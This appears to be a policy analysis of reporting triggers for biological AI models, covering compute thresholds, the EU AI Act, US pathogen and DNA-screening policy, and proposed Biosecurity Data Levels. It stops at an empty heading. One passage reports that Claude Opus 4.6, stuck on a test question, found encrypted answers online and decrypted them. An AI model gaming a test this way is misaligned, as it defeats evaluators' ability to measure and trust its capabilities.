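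Researchers are developing ways to verify how data centres use their chips, mainly for much larger training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries of the work each data centre does, and checks in which a trusted data centre repeats part of a declared run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show that a power meter could detect training at a site whose operator claims only to be running finished models. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, their method caught at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But it works only on a cluster that someone is already monitoring, and it doesn't identify the training data.

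Finding an undeclared cluster is a separate problem, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explicitly excludes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why this is difficult at a small scale. To verify how people use even tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to rule out that anyone had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming cards. A small share of the world's compute could also fall within the verification methods' margin of error.

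A regulator would most likely learn of an unreported run when the developer published a paper about it. The first xTrimoPGLM paper, for example, contained enough detail for outsiders to estimate the compute. Officials could search the literature each year, as Epoch AI did, and compare the results with the reports they had received. If they suspected a violation, the Defense Production Act would let them inspect records and take sworn testimony.

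Discovery would usually come too late to affect the model's release, but the prospect of it would give academic laboratories a reason to report on time. This would not work for a company that kept its model secret, because officials would have to rely on the company's honesty.

### Why incomplete reports could still be useful

Supporters of reporting can reply that it takes little work compared with other forms of regulation. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to the Federal Register. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's working time. That would be a serious burden for an academic laboratory, but few developers of biological models use more than 10^23 FLOP, and a form designed for them could be much shorter.

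Officials would also learn from reports who works at this scale and whom to call if a worrying capability appeared. Even a report that arrived after a model's release could help them reach its developer before it trained a successor. The Commerce Department promised to keep the information confidential, so a developer could describe security measures that it would never publish.

Reporting plausibly deters carelessness, but this claim is harder to support. A laboratory that has to state in writing whether it assessed the risks may decide to assess them. Confidentiality weakens this pressure, since only officials would see a blank answer. Leading language models have many more safeguards than biological models, but their developers also have more money and face more public scrutiny, so the difference isn't evidence that reporting works.

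A developer determined to hide a model could ignore a reporting duty with little chance of being caught. A more common problem, according to Epoch AI's figures, is that most developers publish no evidence that they have assessed the risk. A direct question from a government could change what some of them do, but only if their models are large enough to require a report.

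## Which rules in force today reach biological AI models?

As of November 2026, no federal law in the United States requires a developer to report a biological AI model because of its training compute. The 2023 order's 10^23 threshold ended when the order did, and later federal policies regulate pathogen experiments and DNA orders instead of models. California and New York have compute thresholds, but Evo 2, the largest known biological model, was trained with only about one forty-fourth of the compute needed to reach them. The European Union's AI rules use 10^23 FLOP, but only as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The rules also include a test of what the model generates, which protein and genome models may fail.

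### How the 10^23 threshold ended

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed one reporting threshold for training runs, at 10^26 operations. The biological threshold of 10^23 operations appears only in the proposal's introduction in the Federal Register, so it would not have become part of the regulation. In that introduction, the department asked for comments and promised a separate survey for biological models, but it gave no date for the survey and did not say who would receive it or what questions it would include. Even if the department had finished the rule, a laboratory that trained a protein model with 10^24 operations would not have had to file quarterly notifications under it.

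The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. A new executive order on 23 January required agencies to review what they had done under the old one, but it set no compute threshold. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as proposed.

The rescission removed the instruction to collect reports but left the legal power to collect them in place. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, and the earlier Executive Order 13603 delegated it to the Commerce Department. The department used it for the January 2024 survey without first writing a regulation. While the Act remains in force, a later administration could probably survey developers of biological models the same way, without a new law.

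The department would have to explain how those developers are relevant to national defence. Its 2024 proposal relied mostly on military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which have little to do with a university's protein model. The proposal also covered preparing industry for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons, which fits biology better.

### Federal rules on pathogen research

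In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared in July 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that could both make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it spread more easily, and have serious consequences for society.

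The policy does not prohibit researchers from developing models, or from using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. It does apply when a research proposal includes plans to make or modify, in the laboratory, an agent that came out of computational work, if doing so meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research.

Suppose a university group trains a model on viral proteins, uses it to propose new variants, and then applies for a federal grant to make some of them. The policy requires no special review of the training or the design work. When the group applies, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the experiment could meet the definition. If it could, the group and its university's review committee write an analysis of the risks and benefits. An independent body then examines a fuller version, normally within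 90 days, before the agency decides on funding. The review is the same whether the model was trained with 10^19 or 10^24 FLOP.

This is close to the position of the protein designers who argue that a design becomes a hazard only when someone makes it, and it has the same weakness. If the group posts its model's weights online after the first stage, the policy sets no specific condition on the release, although institutions have a general duty not to publish information that compromises national security. Anyone could then download the model, including people who never apply for a federal grant.

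The exception for entities of concern does reach purely computational research, but it depends on who does the work and where. It covers research in a "country of concern", and research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual. A small model of plant enzymes would lose its federal funding if an American group built it with a laboratory in a country of concern, while a large model of human viruses built entirely at an American university would keep it.

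Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write guidance on how they will apply the policy. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to comply, though those that don't may affect their chances of getting federal money later. An interagency working group will explore further action on private research.

The policy also creates a group under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group's only task is monitoring, and it has no power under the policy to demand information from developers, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes it as an oversight body. According to Nextgov, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens.

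Older biosafety rules also fit AI-generated designs poorly. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines assume a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change, so a biosafety committee can judge the risk of those changes (Pannu 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). But a generative model may draw on anything in its training data, so the researcher may not know in advance what the design will contain. Pannu asked Congress to require the NIH to specify when a biosafety expert must review such designs.

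### Federal rules on DNA orders

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. A team that wants to test a computer-generated design usually has to buy the DNA or print it on a benchtop machine, so the policy can apply to designs from any model, however little compute its training took.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose federal funding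 for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories and companies, including firms that build biological models for their own use, can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. It also cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that current screening tools might not detect some dangerous sequences designed with AI. Under the policy, NIST will test the screening systems. If they fail to detect new designs, a rule that applies only to DNA orders will miss some of the products that worry people most.

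### Voluntary testing and bills in Congress

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for biological risk and works with the companies that make leading language models. Pannu told the subcommittee that those companies could voluntarily give CAISI their safety results, but that no federal law required them to. She added that biological models had not received the same testing.

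She asked Congress to give CAISI the authority to define the small group of biological models that could threaten society, and to update the definition at least every six months. CAISI would also develop ways to test those models before their release, and the results would determine what safeguards each model needs. Such a law, which Congress has not passed, would replace the compute threshold with a test of what models can do.

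Several bills introduced in 2026 deal with biology and AI, but mostly with other parts of the problem:

- S. 3741 would make the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in federal authority.
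- S. 4069 would have NIST define what makes biological data ready for use in AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the standards would apply to some federally funded research.
- S. 3952 would direct NIST to develop standards and evaluation tools for AI. It also includes measures against the unintended use of AI to develop biological and other threats.
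- S. 4363 is an example of a bill that would have the next national biodefence assessment cover the risks of engineering biology.

The data bill could make biological models more capable by easing the shortage of usable data. The commission's summary presents the standards as a way to support innovation and economic growth. If the bill succeeds, a government will have more reason to know which models developers train on the new datasets, but the reporting duty that might have provided this information no longer exists.

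Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January 2027. The review of federal authority proposed in S. 3741 might identify biological models as a gap, but developers would have nothing to report in the meantime.

### State compute thresholds

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Neither law has a lower threshold for biological models.

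The four well-known biological models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP all fall below that threshold, and the table shows by how much. It also includes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 (EU) | Times below 10^26 (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.4 | 44 |
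| ESM3 98B | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9.3 | 93 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 17 | 167 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10^23 | 72 | 725 |

A biological model could eventually reach the state threshold of 10^26 operations. If the record for training compute grew 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's level in February 2025, it would reach the threshold in about 2.9 years, or early 2028. At 2.3-fold a year, the growth rate between xTrimoPGLM-100B and Evo 2, it would take about four and a half years. Few biology developers could pay the roughly $196 million in chip rental that such a run would cost.

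California's law counts the compute used in the developer's later fine-tuning as well as in training the original model. The 2023 order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The difference matters little for biological models at this threshold, because even a fine-tuned Evo 2 would be far below it.

The state laws cover biological risk from general-purpose language models. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and the largest developers must publish how they assess such risks. That could lead a company to examine what its chatbot can do with biological tools, but the developers of those tools would have no duty under these laws.

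### How a model comes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the market. A biological model would have to meet three conditions before the Act's strictest duties for such models applied to its provider:

1. The model must be on the EU market, and its developer must not have built it solely for scientific research.
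2. It must count as a general-purpose AI model. Under the AI Office's 2025 guidelines, this normally means that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and that it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.
3. It must pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this above 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that level.

A provider that meets only the first two conditions must, among other things, keep technical documents and share information with regulators. A provider whose model also poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. This is the closest current equivalent to the reporting rule in the 2023 American order, since it can apply before training ends, but its threshold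 is 100 times higher than the order's biological one.

The EU uses the same 10^23 figure as the American order, but for a different purpose. The EU's figure helps separate models with many uses from those with few. A model that did only one thing would therefore not count as general-purpose, however dangerous it was and however much compute its training took.

### Hopkins's case for including biological models

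Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at the same Johns Hopkins centre as Pannu, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the language test leaves a dangerous gap. Her main example is the largest version of ESM3. Its training used about ten times the threshold amount of compute, but it generates proteins rather than language, so its developer could reasonably conclude that the rules for general-purpose models don't apply.

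Hopkins thinks this conflicts with the rest of the EU's framework. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists biological attacks and accidents among the systemic risks. It covers models that could help more people carry out an attack or make an attack more destructive. She associates the second danger mainly with biological models. The Act's criteria for identifying systemic risk also mention biological sequences, but the Commission can't use those criteria to designate a biological model unless the model first counts as general-purpose.

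Hopkins proposes two ways for the AI Office to close the gap, one of which is to state that protein and DNA sequences are a form of language. The guidelines don't require the language to be human, and "natural language" appears only in a non-exhaustive list of examples. ESM3 and Evo 2 would then qualify at once, because both exceed 10^23 FLOP and generate sequences.

Hopkins's other proposal relies on paragraph 20 of the guidelines, under which a model that fails the usual test can "exceptionally" count as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The AI Office connects generality with communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning. Hopkins argues that ESM3 does all three for proteins because it works across their sequence, structure and function.

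When Hopkins wrote in November 2025, the AI Office had adopted neither reading. She prefers published guidance to decisions on individual models, because such decisions could be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brought to the Office's attention.

### Objections to the two proposals

Treating proteins as language stretches the guidelines more than Hopkins acknowledges. She cites Nvidia's description of Evo 2 as using the "language of life", but a company's metaphor is weak evidence of what a legal term means. The guidelines focus on language because a model that can write about anything can be useful for almost anything, and protein sequences don't have that range. Her reading would also leave out AlphaFold 3, which generates structures rather than sequences.

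Paragraph 20 is a better fit because it directly concerns the range of tasks a model can perform. It could also cover a model below 10^23 FLOP, such as the smaller version of Evo 2, if that model were general enough. But it is hard to decide how wide the range has to be. A biologist would see predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein as different tasks, but a regulator could reasonably see both as one narrow specialty. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the AI Office did not intend the paragraph to cover a whole class of models.

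Hopkins goes further and suggests that even narrow biological models should qualify as general-purpose if users can combine them with others, for example by using a viral genome from one model as input to another. This is the least convincing part of her case, because almost any biological model produces something that another program can use. Applied consistently, this test would erase the distinction between general-purpose models and specialised tools.

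In response to the worry that regulation would stifle research, she points to the exemption for scientific work and the lighter duties for most models. The exemption does protect academic laboratories, but it also limits both of her proposals, because the many models that universities build would stay outside the Act if they qualify for it.

Even a commercial model would at first face only the lighter duties. ESM3 was trained with about a ninth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the AI Office accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose, its provider would have to document it, but would not have to test it for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. The Act also exempts models under free and open-source licences from most of the documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. Evo 2 is fully open, so its developers could use that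 exemption even if they did not qualify for the research exemption.

Either proposal would therefore matter mostly by letting the Commission designate a biological model. The criterion on biological sequences could then have some effect, and the Commission would not have to wait for a model to reach 10^25 FLOP. If training compute had grown 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's level, the largest biological model would have passed that mark in spring 2026. No published model is known to have done so, although a company could have trained one privately.

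Designation would not guarantee a useful assessment. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers already covered by the strictest duties have considerable freedom in how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods and formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Those providers mainly make language models, which testers have more experience with. The problem would probably be worse for protein and genome models, which few developers have tested for dangerous capabilities.

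### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom is funding research on biological risk and seeking access to models by agreement. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on outbreak detection, vaccines and treatments, with £100 million from the government, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, much of it in computing credits and access to their models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide access to its biological models. The lab is part of a £165 million programme described in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab could learn a good deal about the models its partners choose to share, but these agreements do not require other developers to report anything.

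China matters to any rule on biological models because its researchers and companies helped build xTrimoPGLM-100B and many of its developers release their models openly. It also has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk proposes that the US and Chinese governments discuss DNA screening in their talks on AI, partly because it would cost AI developers little. If only American suppliers had to screen, customers could order from suppliers in countries with weaker rules.

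## Could the training data be the trigger instead?

A biological model's training data are probably a better guide to its risk than its training compute. When developers left viral data out of ESM3-open and Evo 2, both models did poorly on viral tasks, even though Evo 2 is the largest known biological model. In February 2026, researchers proposed sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels and restricting access to the riskiest new data. A government could also use the levels to decide which developers must report, but it would have trouble checking what data a developer had used.

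### Why data might be the better guide

If data on dangerous traits are the scarce input, as the National Academies and Epoch AI suggest, a regulator learns more from whether a developer had such data than from how much compute it used. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. Functional data record what a protein or genome does, not just its sequence.

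In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Bioinfohazards*, Pannu explains how sequence data differ from functional data. Sequences are observations. Machines now collect them so cheaply that GenBank, a US public archive, holds more than 40 petabytes of them, mostly without notes on what they do. Functional data come from experiments in which scientists change something and measure the effect, so a model can learn about causes from them. She says it is an open question whether models need functional data or could learn a lot from sequences alone.

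Functional data are also practical to regulate because they are costly to produce. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that computing power and coding skills are now widely available, while biological data remain expensive and take expertise to produce. Far fewer groups can run thousands of experiments on viruses than can rent a hundred chips for a month.

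A trigger based on data would also work at any scale. It could catch a small predictor trained with far less than 10^23 FLOP, or a developer who spends a day fine-tuning a large model on sensitive data.

### Models trained without viral data

ESM3-open is the small, downloadable version of the protein model ESM3. It has 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 98 billion in the largest version, according to *ESM3* by Biohub, the research organisation that now hosts the model. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the developers removed data related to viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. That left 2.78 billion natural proteins.

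The developers also made an unfiltered version, ESM3-small. Rivera reports that ESM3-open was significantly worse than ESM3-small at predicting the fitness of viral proteins, while its general performance hardly fell. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a noticeable drop on virus-related benchmarks, but neither source gives a figure.

Compute probably doesn't explain the gap. One pass through ESM3-open's 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the 2023 order's threshold. An unfiltered model of the same size would need about as much, so a compute threshold would not separate the two models.

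For Evo 2, the developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) gives ethical and safety risks as the reason. The published tests cover three kinds of task:

- **Predicting the next letter of a genome.** The exclusion weakened Evo 2's performance on human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.
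- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** As mentioned earlier, Evo 2's scores for proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements.
- **Generating sequences.** When researchers prompted Evo 2 for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

Evo 2 still performed well on other tasks. Arc Institute reports that it was over 90 per cent accurate at separating harmless from potentially harmful variants of BRCA1, a human gene linked to breast cancer. But there seems to be no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so this doesn't show that the exclusion left its performance intact. The evidence is better for the first version of Evo, which learned from the genomes of bacteria and similar organisms. Rivera reports that leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes did not significantly affect its general performance.

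Training Evo 2 took more than 22 times the order's compute threshold, yet on these tests the model had almost no skill with the viruses that worry biosecurity experts most.

### How far the evidence goes

These results make it likely that viral training data matter for viral tasks. They are much weaker evidence of how much training without those data reduces danger, because the tests don't measure capabilities of concern.

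The tests are also limited. Only 24 of the 217 experiments in ProteinGym involve viral proteins, and protein language models often do badly on viral proteins even when their training data include them. Part of Evo 2's poor score may therefore be due to the difficulty of the task rather than the missing data. The ESM3 comparison avoids this problem, but it used a small model. Nobody has published the same comparison for the 98-billion-parameter version, which might make better use of any related data that remained.

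The evidence isn't fully independent of the policy proposal either. Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, co-authored both the Evo 2 paper and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Hernandez-Boussard's laboratory also advised the Evo 2 team on responsible development.

A bigger gap is that the experiments mainly removed sequences and structures from the training data, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues reserve their strictest controls for functional data. No published experiment tests those controls by training one model with functional data and another without. They say they are assuming functional data matter most, describe their categories as hypotheses, and ask for systematic tests of what each kind of data adds.

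Leaving data out is also a weak safeguard for a model with open weights, because others can later train it on the missing data. This is a reason to control access to the data, so that fewer people can do this.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, by what an AI model could learn from them. Several of the same researchers made the case in an article in *Science* on 5 February 2026. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, summarises the article.

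| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users who pass basic checks |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
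| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make variants from potential pandemic families worse than known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

The names resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated, so an experiment in a level-3 laboratory does not automatically produce BDL-3 data.

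The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open. The introduction to *Bioinfohazards* estimates the restricted share at 1 per cent. Each higher level would add security measures to those of the level below. At BDL-1, data holders would keep logs, limit how much a user could download and look for unusual behaviour. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks in the data, so that officials could trace a leak.

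At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. A British example is OpenSAFELY, which Pannu says covers the clinical data of 95 per cent of the UK population without showing researchers the records. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the environment too, so controlling the data would also control the model's release.

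Some of this technology isn't ready. Existing environments of this kind mostly handle health statistics, and large training runs might need special computing clusters or a partnership with a cloud company. Hidden marks are hard to preserve when people edit the data. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that masking data durably throughout a research project may be impossible.

### Who would classify the data

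The rules would cover only newly created data. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write them. Before collecting data, a project's lead researcher would classify them, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board or its delegates would review the most concerning types of experiment themselves.

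A researcher who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues include this right because of problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide on a request, scientists have complained that decisions are arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible.

They also want the rules to bind all scientists, unlike the July 2026 policy on pathogen research, which binds mainly those with federal funding. If Congress is slow, the NIH could begin with rules for its own grant holders. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss both routes in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* and stress American leadership because most high-level data come from the United States. But Bloomfield and colleagues say the system can last only if every country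 with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

One weakness is that the definitions rely on subjective judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policy for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment, which leads to inconsistent judgements. Yet their own definition of each restricted level begins with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to replace this wording with objective lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two careful researchers could place the same dataset at different levels.

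### From access control to a reporting trigger

Access control requires whoever holds the data to decide who may use them before any training begins. A reporting trigger instead requires the model's developer to tell the government what it is doing with the data, without restricting who can get them.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose using the levels only to control access to data. The levels could also be used to require developers to report any model trained on data at or above a chosen level, whatever the compute. If that level were BDL-3 or lower, a laboratory would have to report even a very small predictor trained on BDL-3 data.

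The number of reports would depend largely on the level chosen. Starting at BDL-1 would catch many ordinary protein models, because large public databases such as UniProt include viral proteins. Most of the 93 models that Epoch AI found to use UniProt would need a report unless their developers had filtered the data. Starting at BDL-3 would produce far fewer reports, because functional data on human viruses are scarce.

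The rule would also need a minimum quantity of sensitive data. Without one, a handful of sensitive records in a dataset of trillions of tokens could trigger a report. A test based on what most of the data is, like the one the 2023 order set with the word "primarily", would miss models that learn about viruses from a small part of their training set.

A similar idea already appears in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's January 2026 proposal for managed access to models, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* also describes. The framework sorts biological tools into four levels of risk. Its example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with functional data.

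The two approaches would work better together. If laboratories had to log everyone who obtained BDL-3 data, officials would know whom to expect reports from, which would help them find small training runs that nobody declared.

### Data that are already public

Access rules can't recall data that thousands of people have already copied. Pannu accepts this and says scrubbing the internet would take a "Herculean effort" and probably wouldn't be worth it. She wants to protect future datasets because large investments in biological data are coming, including the US government's Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on scientific data.

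Restricting only new data would be more effective at the higher levels. Millions of viral sequences are already public, so restricting new ones at BDL-1 would do little to hinder a determined developer. But functional measurements are still scarce, so controls on future BDL-3 and BDL-4 data could cover most of what anyone will ever collect.

Pannu also argues that small barriers would help, since anonymous download is the default today. She worries mainly about small groups and lone actors, not governments, because a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state that would have to protect its own population. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her, supports the controls but gives a reason to doubt that weak ones will last. He notes that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, when stuck on a test question, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. A login page wouldn't be enough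 for the highest levels if AI agents can get past it.

A reporting trigger has no such limit. It could cover a model trained on old public data, because the developer's duty to report would depend on the data it used, whoever controlled the source. Someone would then have to classify existing datasets, which Bloomfield and colleagues leave out of their plan. The board could start with the public databases that developers use most.

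### Data that developers don't know about or disclose

Officials can check reported compute more easily than reported data. Cloud providers can estimate how much compute a developer uses but can't see the training data, and Epoch AI's 2026 survey did not identify the training datasets of about 16 per cent of models. Even a named database may contain material that the developer never examined.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private. Rivera notes that leading developers of language models publish only general descriptions of their training data, including those that release their weights. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says that when a dataset is proprietary or under state control, outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on it can do. A confidential report could give a government some of the missing information if the developer was honest.

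Bloomfield and colleagues propose tracking data from the moment a laboratory creates them. Signed logs would record who obtained or changed a dataset, and anyone who later trained a model could show where the data came from. The scheme would help with new datasets that it covers, but not with copies that people already have. It also depends on every tool and database keeping compatible records, which institutions often resist because of the extra administration.

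Derived data are harder to classify. A viral protein structure predicted from a sequence by a model would count as BDL-1 data, just like one determined by experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues don't set a similar rule for other outputs of a model trained on restricted data. If those outputs had no assigned level, a developer could train a second model on them without having to report it.

### Whether less sensitive data could be enough

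The levels assume that a model's abilities closely match the information in its training data. If a model could learn about dangerous traits from ordinary sequences, the higher levels would restrict the wrong material, and a trigger set at BDL-3 would miss some dangerous models.

*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit concerning capabilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say the framework would need revision if large models could generalise well enough from such limited types of data.

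The results from ESM3-open and Evo 2 suggest that generalisation of this kind is limited so far. Evo 2 could not predict the effects of mutations in human viral proteins, even though its training data included many viruses that infect bacteria. But a future model might use its data more efficiently, and some capabilities of concern may depend more on general biology than on viruses. A regulator that relied on data levels would therefore have to repeat the exclusion tests whenever a much more capable type of model appeared.

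### Vaccines and outbreaks

Vaccine developers need to know how viruses spread and escape immunity, so they need much of the data that the higher levels would restrict. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that critics expect restrictions to slow science and international cooperation, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for responding to epidemics. The National Academies add that leaving out sensitive material usually means leaving out large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI models rely on as much data as possible.

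Pannu replies that access controls can favour defenders, since vaccine researchers would get the data after checks and anonymous users wouldn't. This answers the complaint about exclusion better than the one about delay, because even approved researchers would have to apply first.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another University of Virginia post, considers how the proposal would have applied in early 2020. Scientists shared the virus's first genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its proteins worked, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. The post suggests that much of this work could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

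The proposal includes an exception for serious outbreaks. According to the post, a panel would have had to apply it in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met. An automatic exception wouldn't need a panel, but it would need an earlier signal than a formal pandemic declaration. This is a serious objection to access controls but a much weaker one to a reporting trigger, which would have left every dataset open and only required developers to file a form, perhaps after the emergency.

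### The case for narrow controls

Rivera, writing for EBRC before the levels appeared, supports controls on only a small set of sensitive or potentially high-consequence datasets. One of his concerns is that broad rules would be unfair, because wealthy laboratories could produce their own data or win privileged access while smaller ones went without. Bloomfield and colleagues would address this with public money for a shared secure platform, and user fees could help cover its running costs.

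Rivera's preferred model is the NIH's All of Us programme, which links people's genomes to their medical histories and has three tiers of access. For the upper two, an institution signs a contract, and the user completes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. The user can then start each new project by describing it, without applying again. The programme also supplies cloud computing, so researchers get something in return for the checks. Such a system would be easier on researchers than the approval for each use that Bloomfield and colleagues want at BDL-3, but officials would have less say over what approved users did.

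He would use filtering where it helps, but not as the main safeguard. That view is consistent with a reporting trigger set high, which would demand little of most developers and leave their data unchanged.

### The response since February 2026

Researchers and journalists have taken up the proposal, but no government appears to have adopted it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. But according to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering backed data controls in general, not these five levels.

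The University of Virginia posts praise the proposal and treat the outbreak exception as an implementation problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September paper, recommends similar measures for developers, including checks on where data came from, classification by risk and the selective exclusion of restricted pathogen sequences. It also says controls outside the model matter so much in biology because a genome or protein model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

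The levels could be useful even without a law. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. Shared levels would let developers describe these choices in the same terms, and a journal or funder could ask which level of data each new model was trained on. S. 4069, the bill that would have NIST define AI-ready biological data, could provide a place for labeling data by level if Congress passes it.

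## Could a model's capabilities be the trigger instead?

A trigger based on capabilities would measure what governments worry about, but most of its parts don't exist yet. It needs a list of capabilities of concern, a test for each one and a score at which a legal duty begins. Researchers have proposed several lists, which overlap a good deal, but biological models have few suitable tests and no agreed scores. Experts can also judge a model from its published description, as RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did when they rated 13 of 57 tools "Red". Both methods usually need a finished model. Before training, the best sign of a model's capabilities may be its intended use.

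### Lists of capabilities

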